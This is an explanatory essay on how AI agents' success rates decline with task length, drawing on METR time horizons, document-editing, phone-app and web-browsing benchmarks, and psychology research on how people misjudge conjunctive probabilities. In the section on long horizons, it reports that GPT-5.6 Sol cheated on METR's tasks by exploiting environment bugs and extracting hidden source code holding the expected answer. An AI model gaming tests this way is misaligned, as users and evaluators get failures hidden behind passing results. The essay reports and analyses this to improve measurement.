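A higher average success rate doesn't help a user whose own tasks are hard. If the firm's invoices are all messy scans, its 50-step jobs succeed 8% of the time, however well the agent does for other customers. If long tasks are more likely than short ones to be hard, the success rate can fall faster with task length than results on short tasks would suggest.

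### Hazard rates that appear to fall

This matters for the question of whether agents have a half-life. Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, which persuaded Ord to drop his constant-hazard hypothesis, used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. If k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the half-life model. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

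These values of k make a large difference on tasks shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon but different k.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half of it | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

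With k = 0.6, the agent is worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones. The longest task it can complete 99% of the time is about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon, instead of 1/69. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, that is about 31 seconds instead of nine minutes. But the log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, though the data are not enough to show which curve is right.

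A value of k below 1 still doesn't show that the hazard rate falls during an individual run. METR's curves compare different tasks, and the long ones are not continuations of the short ones. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but differed in difficulty. Fitting a Weibull curve to the combined results gave k = 0.53, lower than the values for most real agents. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

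Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the hazard rate changes during a task, comparing how often agents complete a task twice in two attempts with how often they complete a task of similar difficulty that is twice as long. If the hazard rate is constant, the two are equally likely. If it rises during a task, the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, so success on the longer task is less likely than two successes on the shorter one. If it falls, success on the longer task is more likely.

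Zhao found no model in METR's data whose hazard rate clearly fell. For the five strongest models in the first data release, the rate appeared to rise. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the second release. Three of five leading models showed one when Zhao compared runs started at different times, but none of ten models did in an analysis limited to tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even the clearest of these results depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data. Zhao has to assume that the range of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Interpreting the result as a change within a run also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise the apparent rise could mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Testing this would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.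 For now, the finding that success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts is compatible with runs that become riskier as they go on.

### Two comparisons with the rule

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with length than the multiplication rule predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to two hours) and 52.1% on very long ones.

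Evidence for a faster decline than the multiplication rule predicts comes from two models. If medium tasks count as twice the length of short ones and long tasks as four times the length, the rule predicts that Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks, would complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long ones. It completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of the medium tasks, compared with the 28.6% the rule predicts.

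The full results do not support the general claim. The average success rate on long tasks was 50.5%, well above the 34% that the multiplication rule predicts (0.763⁴). Some of this gap comes from averaging models of very different ability, which has the same effect as mixing easy and hard tasks. Applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging the predictions gives 46%. Eight of the ten models did better than the rule predicted on long tasks, but six did worse on medium ones.

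These comparisons also depend on how much longer the long tasks are. Measured by human time, they are at least six times as long as the short ones, not four. With a factor of six, all ten models do better than the rule predicts. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. The results also differ by type of work. Average partial scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

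Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to correlation between errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Such persistence lowers success if agents can recover from errors, but if any error is fatal, correlation raises success for a given average p, because more runs are free of errors. Khanal and colleagues also found that the model GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks are harder from the start.

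The projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* cannot be reproduced from the average per-step reliability it reports. The paper gives that average as 0.61 and says it used the multiplication rule to project success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100 steps. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No other single value of p fits either, since 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986. Averaging separate projections for many combinations of model and task could produce such a curve, because the most reliable combinations would keep the average up. The paper does not say it did this, and without a formula its projections cannot be used as forecasts.

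Its direct measurements are more informative. In one experiment, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of items, using a tool to reveal each link. Only the chain's length varied, so longer tasks involved the same kind of work as shorter ones.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
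| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

Under the multiplication rule, doubling the length squares the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B should have completed about 75% of the 16-link chains, but it completed only 13%. All three models did worse at 16 links than the rule predicts. Judging from the percentages, though, there were probably only about 15 attempts at each length, and DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be chance. One contributing problem was output that the software could not interpret as a valid action, which appeared in 21% of runs across the study and became more common as tasks got longer.

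These models are well behind the current ones, so the length at which they failed is weak evidence about today's agents. But the way their success declined supports the idea that a mixture of tasks can hide how success falls with length within each kind. Success fell slowly with length in the varied tasks of Khanal and colleagues, but it fell faster than the multiplication rule predicts on a single task that varied only in length.

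## Measured success rates as tasks get longer

The half-life model and the objections to it are both based on METR's time horizons. These come mostly from software tasks with clear pass criteria, and they become unreliable for the longest tasks. Other benchmarks cover document editing, phone apps and web browsing, and measure task length in other ways.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates.

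METR then runs each agent six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the curve uses the logarithm of human time. An increase from one hour to two therefore counts the same as one from four to eight. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

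| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (not robust) |

The figure for o3 comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). All of these estimates are uncertain. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so that model's lead over GPT-5 could easily be noise. The last row uses a newer and larger set of tasks than the others. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 older models, and most of the new values fell within the old ranges. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had also affected the results.

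METR says that a 50% horizon falls somewhere between even odds on every task of that length and certain success on half of them with certain failure on the rest. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If every task had even odds, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the horizon alone is a weak guide to the odds on any particular one.

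METR's definition of a long task is also narrower than the multiplication rule's. It includes only work that people could not trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the invoice job is a short task done 20 times. An agent with a horizon of several hours could still get one of the 20 invoices wrong.

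### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon; the ratio would be 0.32 if the hazard rate were constant. The two horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, so the ratio has probably not changed much on average, though it can differ between models.

The ratio depends on the steepness of the fitted curve. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

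where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. Success is 80% when (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), and its ratio to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the ratio is 0.25. It reaches 0.32 when β is about 1.22 and 0.5 when β is 2.

METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve fitted to all the tasks, including some much longer or shorter than either horizon. A few faulty short tasks that no agent could pass would flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even for an agent that was otherwise reliable on short tasks. METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons partly because they are sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. Measuring them would also require many more tasks, most of them very short.

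A larger ratio does not mean a better agent. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of two hours has a ratio of 0.5. Another with horizons of 12 and three hours has a ratio of 0.25, but it can do longer tasks at either success rate.

The ratio also does not show how the hazard rate changes during a run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is compatible with a constant hazard rate on tasks of mixed difficulty. Such a mixture cannot raise the ratio above 0.32, so a higher value would suggest that risk rises during a run, or that long tasks are harder per minute of human time than short ones.

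The 50% and 80% horizons also leave much of the success-rate curve undetermined. The table shows three curves with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the first two also match its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as METR uses | 15 minutes | 38 seconds | 9% |
| Weibull | 15 minutes | 21 seconds | 1% |
| Constant hazard rate | 19 minutes | 51 seconds | 0.1% |

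Someone who knew both horizons exactly would still not know whether the model completes one ten-hour task in 11 or one in 110.

### Long horizons and cheating

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent often fails them. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

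On METR's standard test setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's 50% horizon in June, which differ only in how they treat these runs.

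| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

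Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating, but counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. When code passes the tests only by exploiting them, a person who wants working software gets a failure that the test results don't reveal.

Even a precise horizon on METR's tasks would not transfer directly to other jobs. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most work depends on context and other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with different horizons.

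### Repeated edits to a document

A long job may also consist of many small requests that each change the same document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested how well the content survives these changes. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles and accounting ledgers.

Grading an edit usually requires a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoid needing one by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. In one pair, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original.

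The model carries out each half of this round trip in a new session, with no memory of the other half. A program then scores how similar the result is to the original in content rather than wording, so changing 200 g of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. Each round trip after the first starts with the document the previous one produced, and ten round trips make 20 interactions.

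Laban and colleagues published these results for three leading models in April 2026. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

The three models' similarity scores fell by 25 points on average, and the average fall across all 19 models in the study was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point fall as corruption of 25% of document content. It is not the share of runs that failed, and it may differ from the share of words or numbers that were wrong, because the score gives some parts of a document more weight than others. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%.

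The damage was also less gradual than the average suggests. In many round trips the models preserved the document almost perfectly, and critical failures caused more than 80% of the total loss for every model. A user could therefore see several clean edits before one that ruins a large part of the file. With the leading models, most of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which can be harder to spot than a missing section.

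The critical failures allow a rough check of whether the hazard rate is constant. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its first round trips. At that rate, 49% of its runs would include at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 38% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 77%, but the actual figure was 50%.

Part of the reason is probably that some documents were much easier than others. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code over all 20 interactions with almost no loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Repetition also helped. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models repeated some of them. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after 20 interactions when it repeated a single pair and 67% when the edits varied.

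Scores after one round trip poorly predicted scores after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Document size also mattered more as the edits went on. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, though more slowly, and dropped below 60%.

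In the main test, models rewrote the documents directly, without tools. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 interactions, these models scored about six points lower on average than they had without tools. The researchers acknowledge that a better-designed agent might do better.

The paper lists several other limits. The method works only for edits that can be reversed, which excludes much ordinary rewriting. It cannot show which half of a round trip caused an error. The scores may also be too high, because a model can do a simplified version of the first edit, which is then easier to undo. An AI judge found that 16.7% of the instructions were only partly carried out. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the documents between edits, and an attentive user might have caught a serious error before the next request.

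### Phone tasks grouped by number of steps

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured task length in *AppSim-Bench* by the number of steps a person needs. They built working imitations of 17 phone apps, including WeChat, Amazon and Spotify, and wrote 557 tasks for them. An agent succeeds only if it meets the whole goal, such as placing the right order. The results date from September 2026.

| Agent | Up to 5 steps | 6 to 10 steps | 11 or more steps |
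|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 31% | 14% |

All 19 agents did worse on medium tasks than on short ones, and worse still on long ones. But the decline doesn't follow the multiplication rule. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 59% of short tasks. If medium tasks are about twice as long, the rule predicts that it would complete 35% of them (0.59²), but it completed 54%. Its success rate on long tasks was close to the 29% (0.54²) that the rule predicts if length doubles again.

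The agents failed many tasks for reasons that had little to do with length. Even the best agent failed about 40% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer. The choice of apps mattered almost as much as the number of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 60% of tasks in the Chinese apps and 40% in the English ones. Most agents also completed fewer than 15% of the tasks with a numerical cutoff, such as a maximum price.

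Feng and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, so some agents may have failed long tasks because they ran out of steps. Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit in 14 runs. If all 14 were long tasks that it would have completed with more steps, its success rate on long tasks would rise to 44%, still below its 53% on medium ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the limit in 33 runs. Under the same assumption, its rate on long tasks would rise to 53%, which would remove nearly all of the drop.

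That is the most favorable case for Claude Opus 4.7, but it is unlikely. In 27 of its 33 runs that reached the limit, it repeated the same action at least three times in a row. Such repetition often means that an agent is stuck, though it can be legitimate, as when an agent scrolls down a long list.

### When more steps raise the success rate

The limit on steps made a much larger difference on long web tasks. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 tasks based largely on people's real browsing histories. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, check each one's profile page and list them in a spreadsheet. Tasks have about six requirements on average, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. An AI model graded the runs, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with people about success or failure 93% of the time.

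In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed it 100 steps. Its success rate rose to 59.5% by 150 steps and 76.5% by 200.

Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer, but much of the drop came from the 100-step limit, which stopped the agent before it had finished. Under that limit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones, with difficulty based mainly on the number of steps and websites involved. Doubling the limit raised its success rate on a set of 76 hard tasks from about 10% to 64.5%.

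This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent becomes less likely to succeed the longer it runs. A higher limit gives the agent time to finish the work or repair mistakes without changing the number of steps the task requires, so the result is consistent with the multiplication rule. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about as much credit per step with the higher limit as with the lower one, so its later steps were still productive on average.

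Extra steps help only if the agent is making progress. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed one of the 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and still only one within 200. It reached the 200-step limit in only about a tenth of its runs. It often switched between browser tabs without completing any part of the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 also had some failures of this kind. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and looking up baseball games, then used the remaining 60 without writing the required summary. Jang and colleagues estimate that it would have failed at least 14% of the tasks even with unlimited steps.

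The same step limit can also be stricter for one agent than for another. Claude Opus 4.6 took one action per step, while GPT-5.4 averaged about two, so GPT-5.4 could take roughly twice as many actions in 100 steps. It still completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, at 33.5%. More steps also take more time and money. Running Claude Opus 4.6 for 100 steps took about 30 minutes and $2.50 per task.

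## How people judge the odds that every step succeeds

Before handing over the 50-step invoice job, the firm has to judge how likely the agent is to get every step right. Success on every step is a *conjunctive event*, one that happens only if all of its component events happen. Psychologists have studied how people judge the odds of such events since at least the late 1960s, mostly with marbles, spinners and yearly risks. Participants usually overestimated the odds, but the averages combine people who reasoned in very different ways.

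### Bets on a run of red marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the gambles.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
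| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven, though both times they were less likely to win the bet they chose. Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge the probability of a compound event to be closer to the probability of its components than it is. Seven reds in a row therefore seem more likely than they are when each draw has a 90% chance of red, and at least one red in seven seems less likely than it is when each draw has a 10% chance.

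Each of these choices lowered people's chance of winning by only two percentage points, and the choices show which bet people preferred but not by how much. Numerical estimates reveal a larger error. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) cites a figure from Bar-Hillel's study, in which people put the chance of three 25% events all happening at 15%, when it is 1.6%. In a 1971 study by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, people put the chance of three 50% events all happening at 30%, when it is 12.5%.

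The bet on at least one red also applies to agents. With a 2% error rate per step, the invoice agent has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. Someone who estimates that chance by starting from the 2% will probably guess too low.

### Anchoring on a single step

Tversky and Kahneman explain these errors by *anchoring*. People start from a number they already have and adjust it, but usually not far enough. In a conjunctive event, the natural starting point is the chance of success at any one stage. Someone who knows the invoice agent gets 98% of its steps right would therefore start at 98%, lower the figure because there are 50 steps, and stop well above 36%.

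They also found anchoring in ordinary arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted from there, so the group that began with large numbers gave higher estimates.

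A plan such as developing a new product succeeds only if every step in a series goes right. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who anchor on the odds of each step will be too optimistic about whether the plan will succeed or finish on time. Such people will also underestimate the risk that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will break down, because it has many essential parts and any one of them can cause it to fail.

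Anchoring predicts the direction of the error but not how far people adjust, so we can't use it to estimate what a user would expect from a 50-step run.

### More practice with the parts

People may judge joint events badly only because they don't know well enough how likely each part is. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested this in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* with 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. Each student saw five boxes of solid and striped marbles on a screen. The share of solid marbles was 95% in two boxes and 80%, 50% and 20% in the other three.

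The students watched 40 marbles come out of each box, in a mix that exactly matched the box's contents. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing two given marbles, one from each of two boxes. More accurate answers improved their odds of a bonus. All but two students, who dropped out after the first round, then repeated the whole procedure.

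| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true chance, single draws | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with the true chance, joint draws | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Average overestimate, single draws | 3 points | 4 points |
| Average overestimate, joint draws | 18 points | 17 points |

With more experience, the students got better at telling which joint draws were more likely, but they still overestimated how likely the draws were by about as much as before. If users of agents behave the same way, they may learn with practice that long jobs are riskier than short ones but still not know how risky the long ones are.

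Some of the overestimate may come from people avoiding extreme answers. The students put the chance of drawing a solid marble from the 95% boxes at only about 83%, and the chance of drawing a striped one, which was really 5%, at about 25%. These errors nearly cancel out over single draws, because each likely marble has an unlikely counterpart. Joint draws tend to be unlikely, so estimates too close to the middle would be too high on average even if people combined the numbers correctly.

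In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues tried to make combining the estimates easier. In each of three rounds, 41 students watched 100 marbles from each of four boxes. About half of the students could see their own estimate for each box on the screen while they judged the joint draws, and the rest had to remember their estimates.

The memory aid cut the average overestimate from 20 points to 8 and raised the correlation with the true chances from 0.38 to 0.71. However, the students with the aid judged the single boxes more accurately from the first round, when the aid could hardly have helped, so part of the difference may come from which students happened to be in each group.

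The aid also worked much better for some students than for others. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who had it almost never rated a joint draw as more likely than one of its parts, while 6 did so more than 90% of the time. Those 6 gave the most consistent answers, which suggests they were following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Nilsson and colleagues think the rule is a weighted average. A person takes the chances of the two events and averages them, giving more weight to the lower one:

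estimate = w × lower chance + (1 − w) × higher chance,

where w is between 0.5 and 1. They set w at 0.8 in advance, based on simulations and earlier data. For two steps with success rates of 80% and 95%, the estimate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 95%, or 83%. The product is 76%.

An average is never lower than its lowest component, so this rule always gives a run at least as high a chance of success as its weakest step. It still ranks joint events in roughly the right order, because lowering the chance of either component lowers the average. That would explain how the students could improve their ranking while still overestimating the odds.

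In the first experiment, this model predicted the answers better than multiplication did for 14 of the 19 students whose answers were consistent enough to analyze. In the second round, it did better for 13 of 21, which could be due to chance. In the second experiment, it did better for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that people average when multiplying takes too much mental effort.

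For the invoice agent, the weighted average is 98% whatever the weights, because all 50 steps have the same 98% success rate. The multiplication rule gives 36%. Applying the weighted average to 50 steps is an extrapolation, because the students judged pairs, and nobody knows whether a person who averages two numbers would also average 50.

Averaging doesn't always produce an overestimate, either. If the students averaged their own estimates for the two 95% boxes, they would have put the chance of two solid marbles at about 82%, below the true 90%, because they underestimated each box by more than averaging raises the result. With 95% steps, the true chance of success falls to roughly 82% after four steps, so the averaged estimate would be too high only for longer runs. A user who underrates an agent's individual steps might therefore be too pessimistic about very short runs and too optimistic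 about long ones.

### Three spinners

Fischhoff tested three events instead of two. He showed people, mostly students, sets of three partly black spinners and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. Some people instead received the three probabilities as numbers. Everyone judged 12 sets, for which the true chance was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%.

The probability that three events all happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Fischhoff calls this the conjunction rule, and only 22% of people followed it in all 12 sets. In the table, 45% of people broke it at most twice, and 27% broke it at least ten times.

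| True chance | Average estimate, everyone | People who mostly kept the rule | People who mostly broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 32% | 15% | 53% |
| 1.6% | 14% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 1.5% | 19% |

Breaking the rule means giving a high estimate, so some difference between the groups is inevitable. Even so, people who kept the rule were close to the truth for the 12.5% sets but overestimated the rarest sets about sevenfold.

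These results also show how well averaging describes judgments of more than two events. For three spinners that were each half black, averaging gives 50% and multiplying gives 12.5%. People who mostly broke the rule gave a mean estimate of 53%, close to the averaging figure. Those who mostly kept it gave a mean of 20%, and the mean for everyone was 34%. So pure averaging describes a minority of people here, while many others lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

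Both groups judged single spinners quite accurately and about equally well. The errors therefore came from combining the chances, not from misjudging how large the black areas were.

Fischhoff also gave people three blank spinners and asked them to color part of each one black so that the chance of all three arrows stopping on black would be 25%. On average, they made each spinner about 38% black, which gives a chance of only about 6%. To reach 25%, each spinner would have to be 63% black. A firm that made the same mistake when deciding how reliable each of an agent's steps needs to be would set its standard far too low.

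Changing the description of the task made little difference. In one version, people could win an imaginary $100, and in another the game moved to the next spinner only if the previous one had stopped in the black. This sequential version is more like an agent's run, but the estimates were no better. The estimates also changed little when the spinners stood for the chances that a landfill would leak, that the leak would reach someone and that the person would fall ill. People gave similar answers whether the person at risk was themselves or somebody else, so Fischhoff found no sign of wishful thinking. He notes that real stakes might have a different effect.

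People also underestimated the chance that at least one of many events happens. For 12 spinners of various sizes, they put the chance that at least one would stop in the black at 67%. According to their own estimates for the individual spinners, it should have been above 99%.

### Risks that build up over the years

Studies of cumulative risk come closer to the length of an agent's run, because participants judge the same small danger repeated over many years. A house with a 0.5% chance of damage from a natural hazard each year has a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of getting through 50 years unharmed. An agent whose steps are each 99.5% reliable has the same chance of completing a 50-step task.

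In *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked people how likely someone was to avoid pregnancy over time with different contraceptives. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2008) report in *Understanding Cumulative Risk* that only half of the participants realized that this chance keeps falling. The others thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Many who knew that it falls underestimated how fast. They also failed to notice that a small difference in short-term risk can become a large one. For example, yearly risks of 1% and 3% seem similar, but over ten years they grow to about 10% and 26%.

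Doyle (1997) asked similar questions about contraceptives and natural hazards over periods from one month to 50 years. Again, half the participants failed to see that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls over time, but only a quarter made this mistake for natural hazards. People may understand how risk accumulates better in some settings than in others, and findings about one kind of risk may not apply to AI agents.

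Doyle also found people who made the opposite error. Among the participants who knew that the chance of escaping harm falls over time, only two calculated it correctly. Many multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years and subtracted the result from 100%. Others started from the one-year figure and subtracted a fixed amount each time. Both methods make the chance of escape fall too quickly. When Doyle asked for the chance of being harmed at least once, some people multiplied the risk by the number of years and gave answers above 100%.

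These methods give similar results for short tasks but lead to opposite conclusions for long ones. The table shows the result of each method for an agent whose steps each succeed 98% of the time. These results are calculated, not taken from people's answers.

| Method | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the success rates | 96% | 82% | 36% |
| Assume that the chance stays the same | 98% | 98% | 98% |
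| Add up the error rates and subtract from 100% | 96% | 80% | 0% |

A user who assumes that the chance of success stays the same however many steps there are would confidently give the agent the 50-step job, while one who adds up the error rates would conclude that the agent is certain to fail.

More recent work on floods also found two groups of people. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, report that one group severely underestimated the risk of a flood over time, while the other moderately overestimated it. The first group also made riskier insurance choices. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, conclude from earlier research that people underestimate cumulative risks on average, but note that the average may hide these two groups.

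The same could be true of agent users. If most of them overestimated the odds that a long run succeeds and the rest underestimated them, the average would show overconfidence. Telling everyone to expect less would then make the second group's estimates worse.

### A different error from the "Linda" problem

Overestimating a conjunctive event is easy to confuse with the *conjunction fallacy*, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1983. In their best-known example, people read a description of a woman named Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. Many then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

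The conjunction fallacy is an inconsistency between two judgments, while an overestimate is a judgment above the true chance. Either can occur without the other. Someone who gives the invoice agent a 60% chance of getting all 50 steps right has not committed the fallacy, since 60% is below the 98% chance for a single step, but the estimate is still far above the true 36%. Now suppose someone believes two steps have success rates of 60% and 70%, when the real rates are 80% and 95%. If they put the chance of both succeeding at 65%, they commit the fallacy, because 65% exceeds 60%, but they underestimate the true chance, which is 76%.

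The usual explanation of the Linda problem is that her description fits a feminist, so the more detailed story seems more plausible. Fischhoff takes the results with artificial events, such as marble draws and spinners, as a sign that people overestimate conjunctions even without a rich causal story to mislead them. Nilsson and colleagues see a closer connection between overestimation and the conjunction fallacy, since a person who averages the probabilities of the parts will often both overestimate the joint event and judge it more likely than one of its parts. Their students did both in about half of the joint draws in the first experiment.

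If an agent presents a detailed and convincing plan, the detail might make success seem more likely to users, who would then also be making the conjunction error seen in the Linda problem. But users could overestimate the agent's chances of success without seeing any plan.

### From marbles to an agent's steps

In these experiments, as in an agent's run, several things must all go right, and a person has to judge the chance of that without calculating it on paper. People overestimated the chance of joint events even when they could see each spinner or had watched many marbles come out of each box, which suggests that the error doesn't depend on not knowing the odds of each part.

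But users are rarely told an agent's per-step reliability. They may just ask themselves whether the agent is good at bookkeeping, without thinking of the job as 50 steps. In that case they have no per-step odds to average or multiply, and any overestimate must come from something else, such as a few good results on small jobs.

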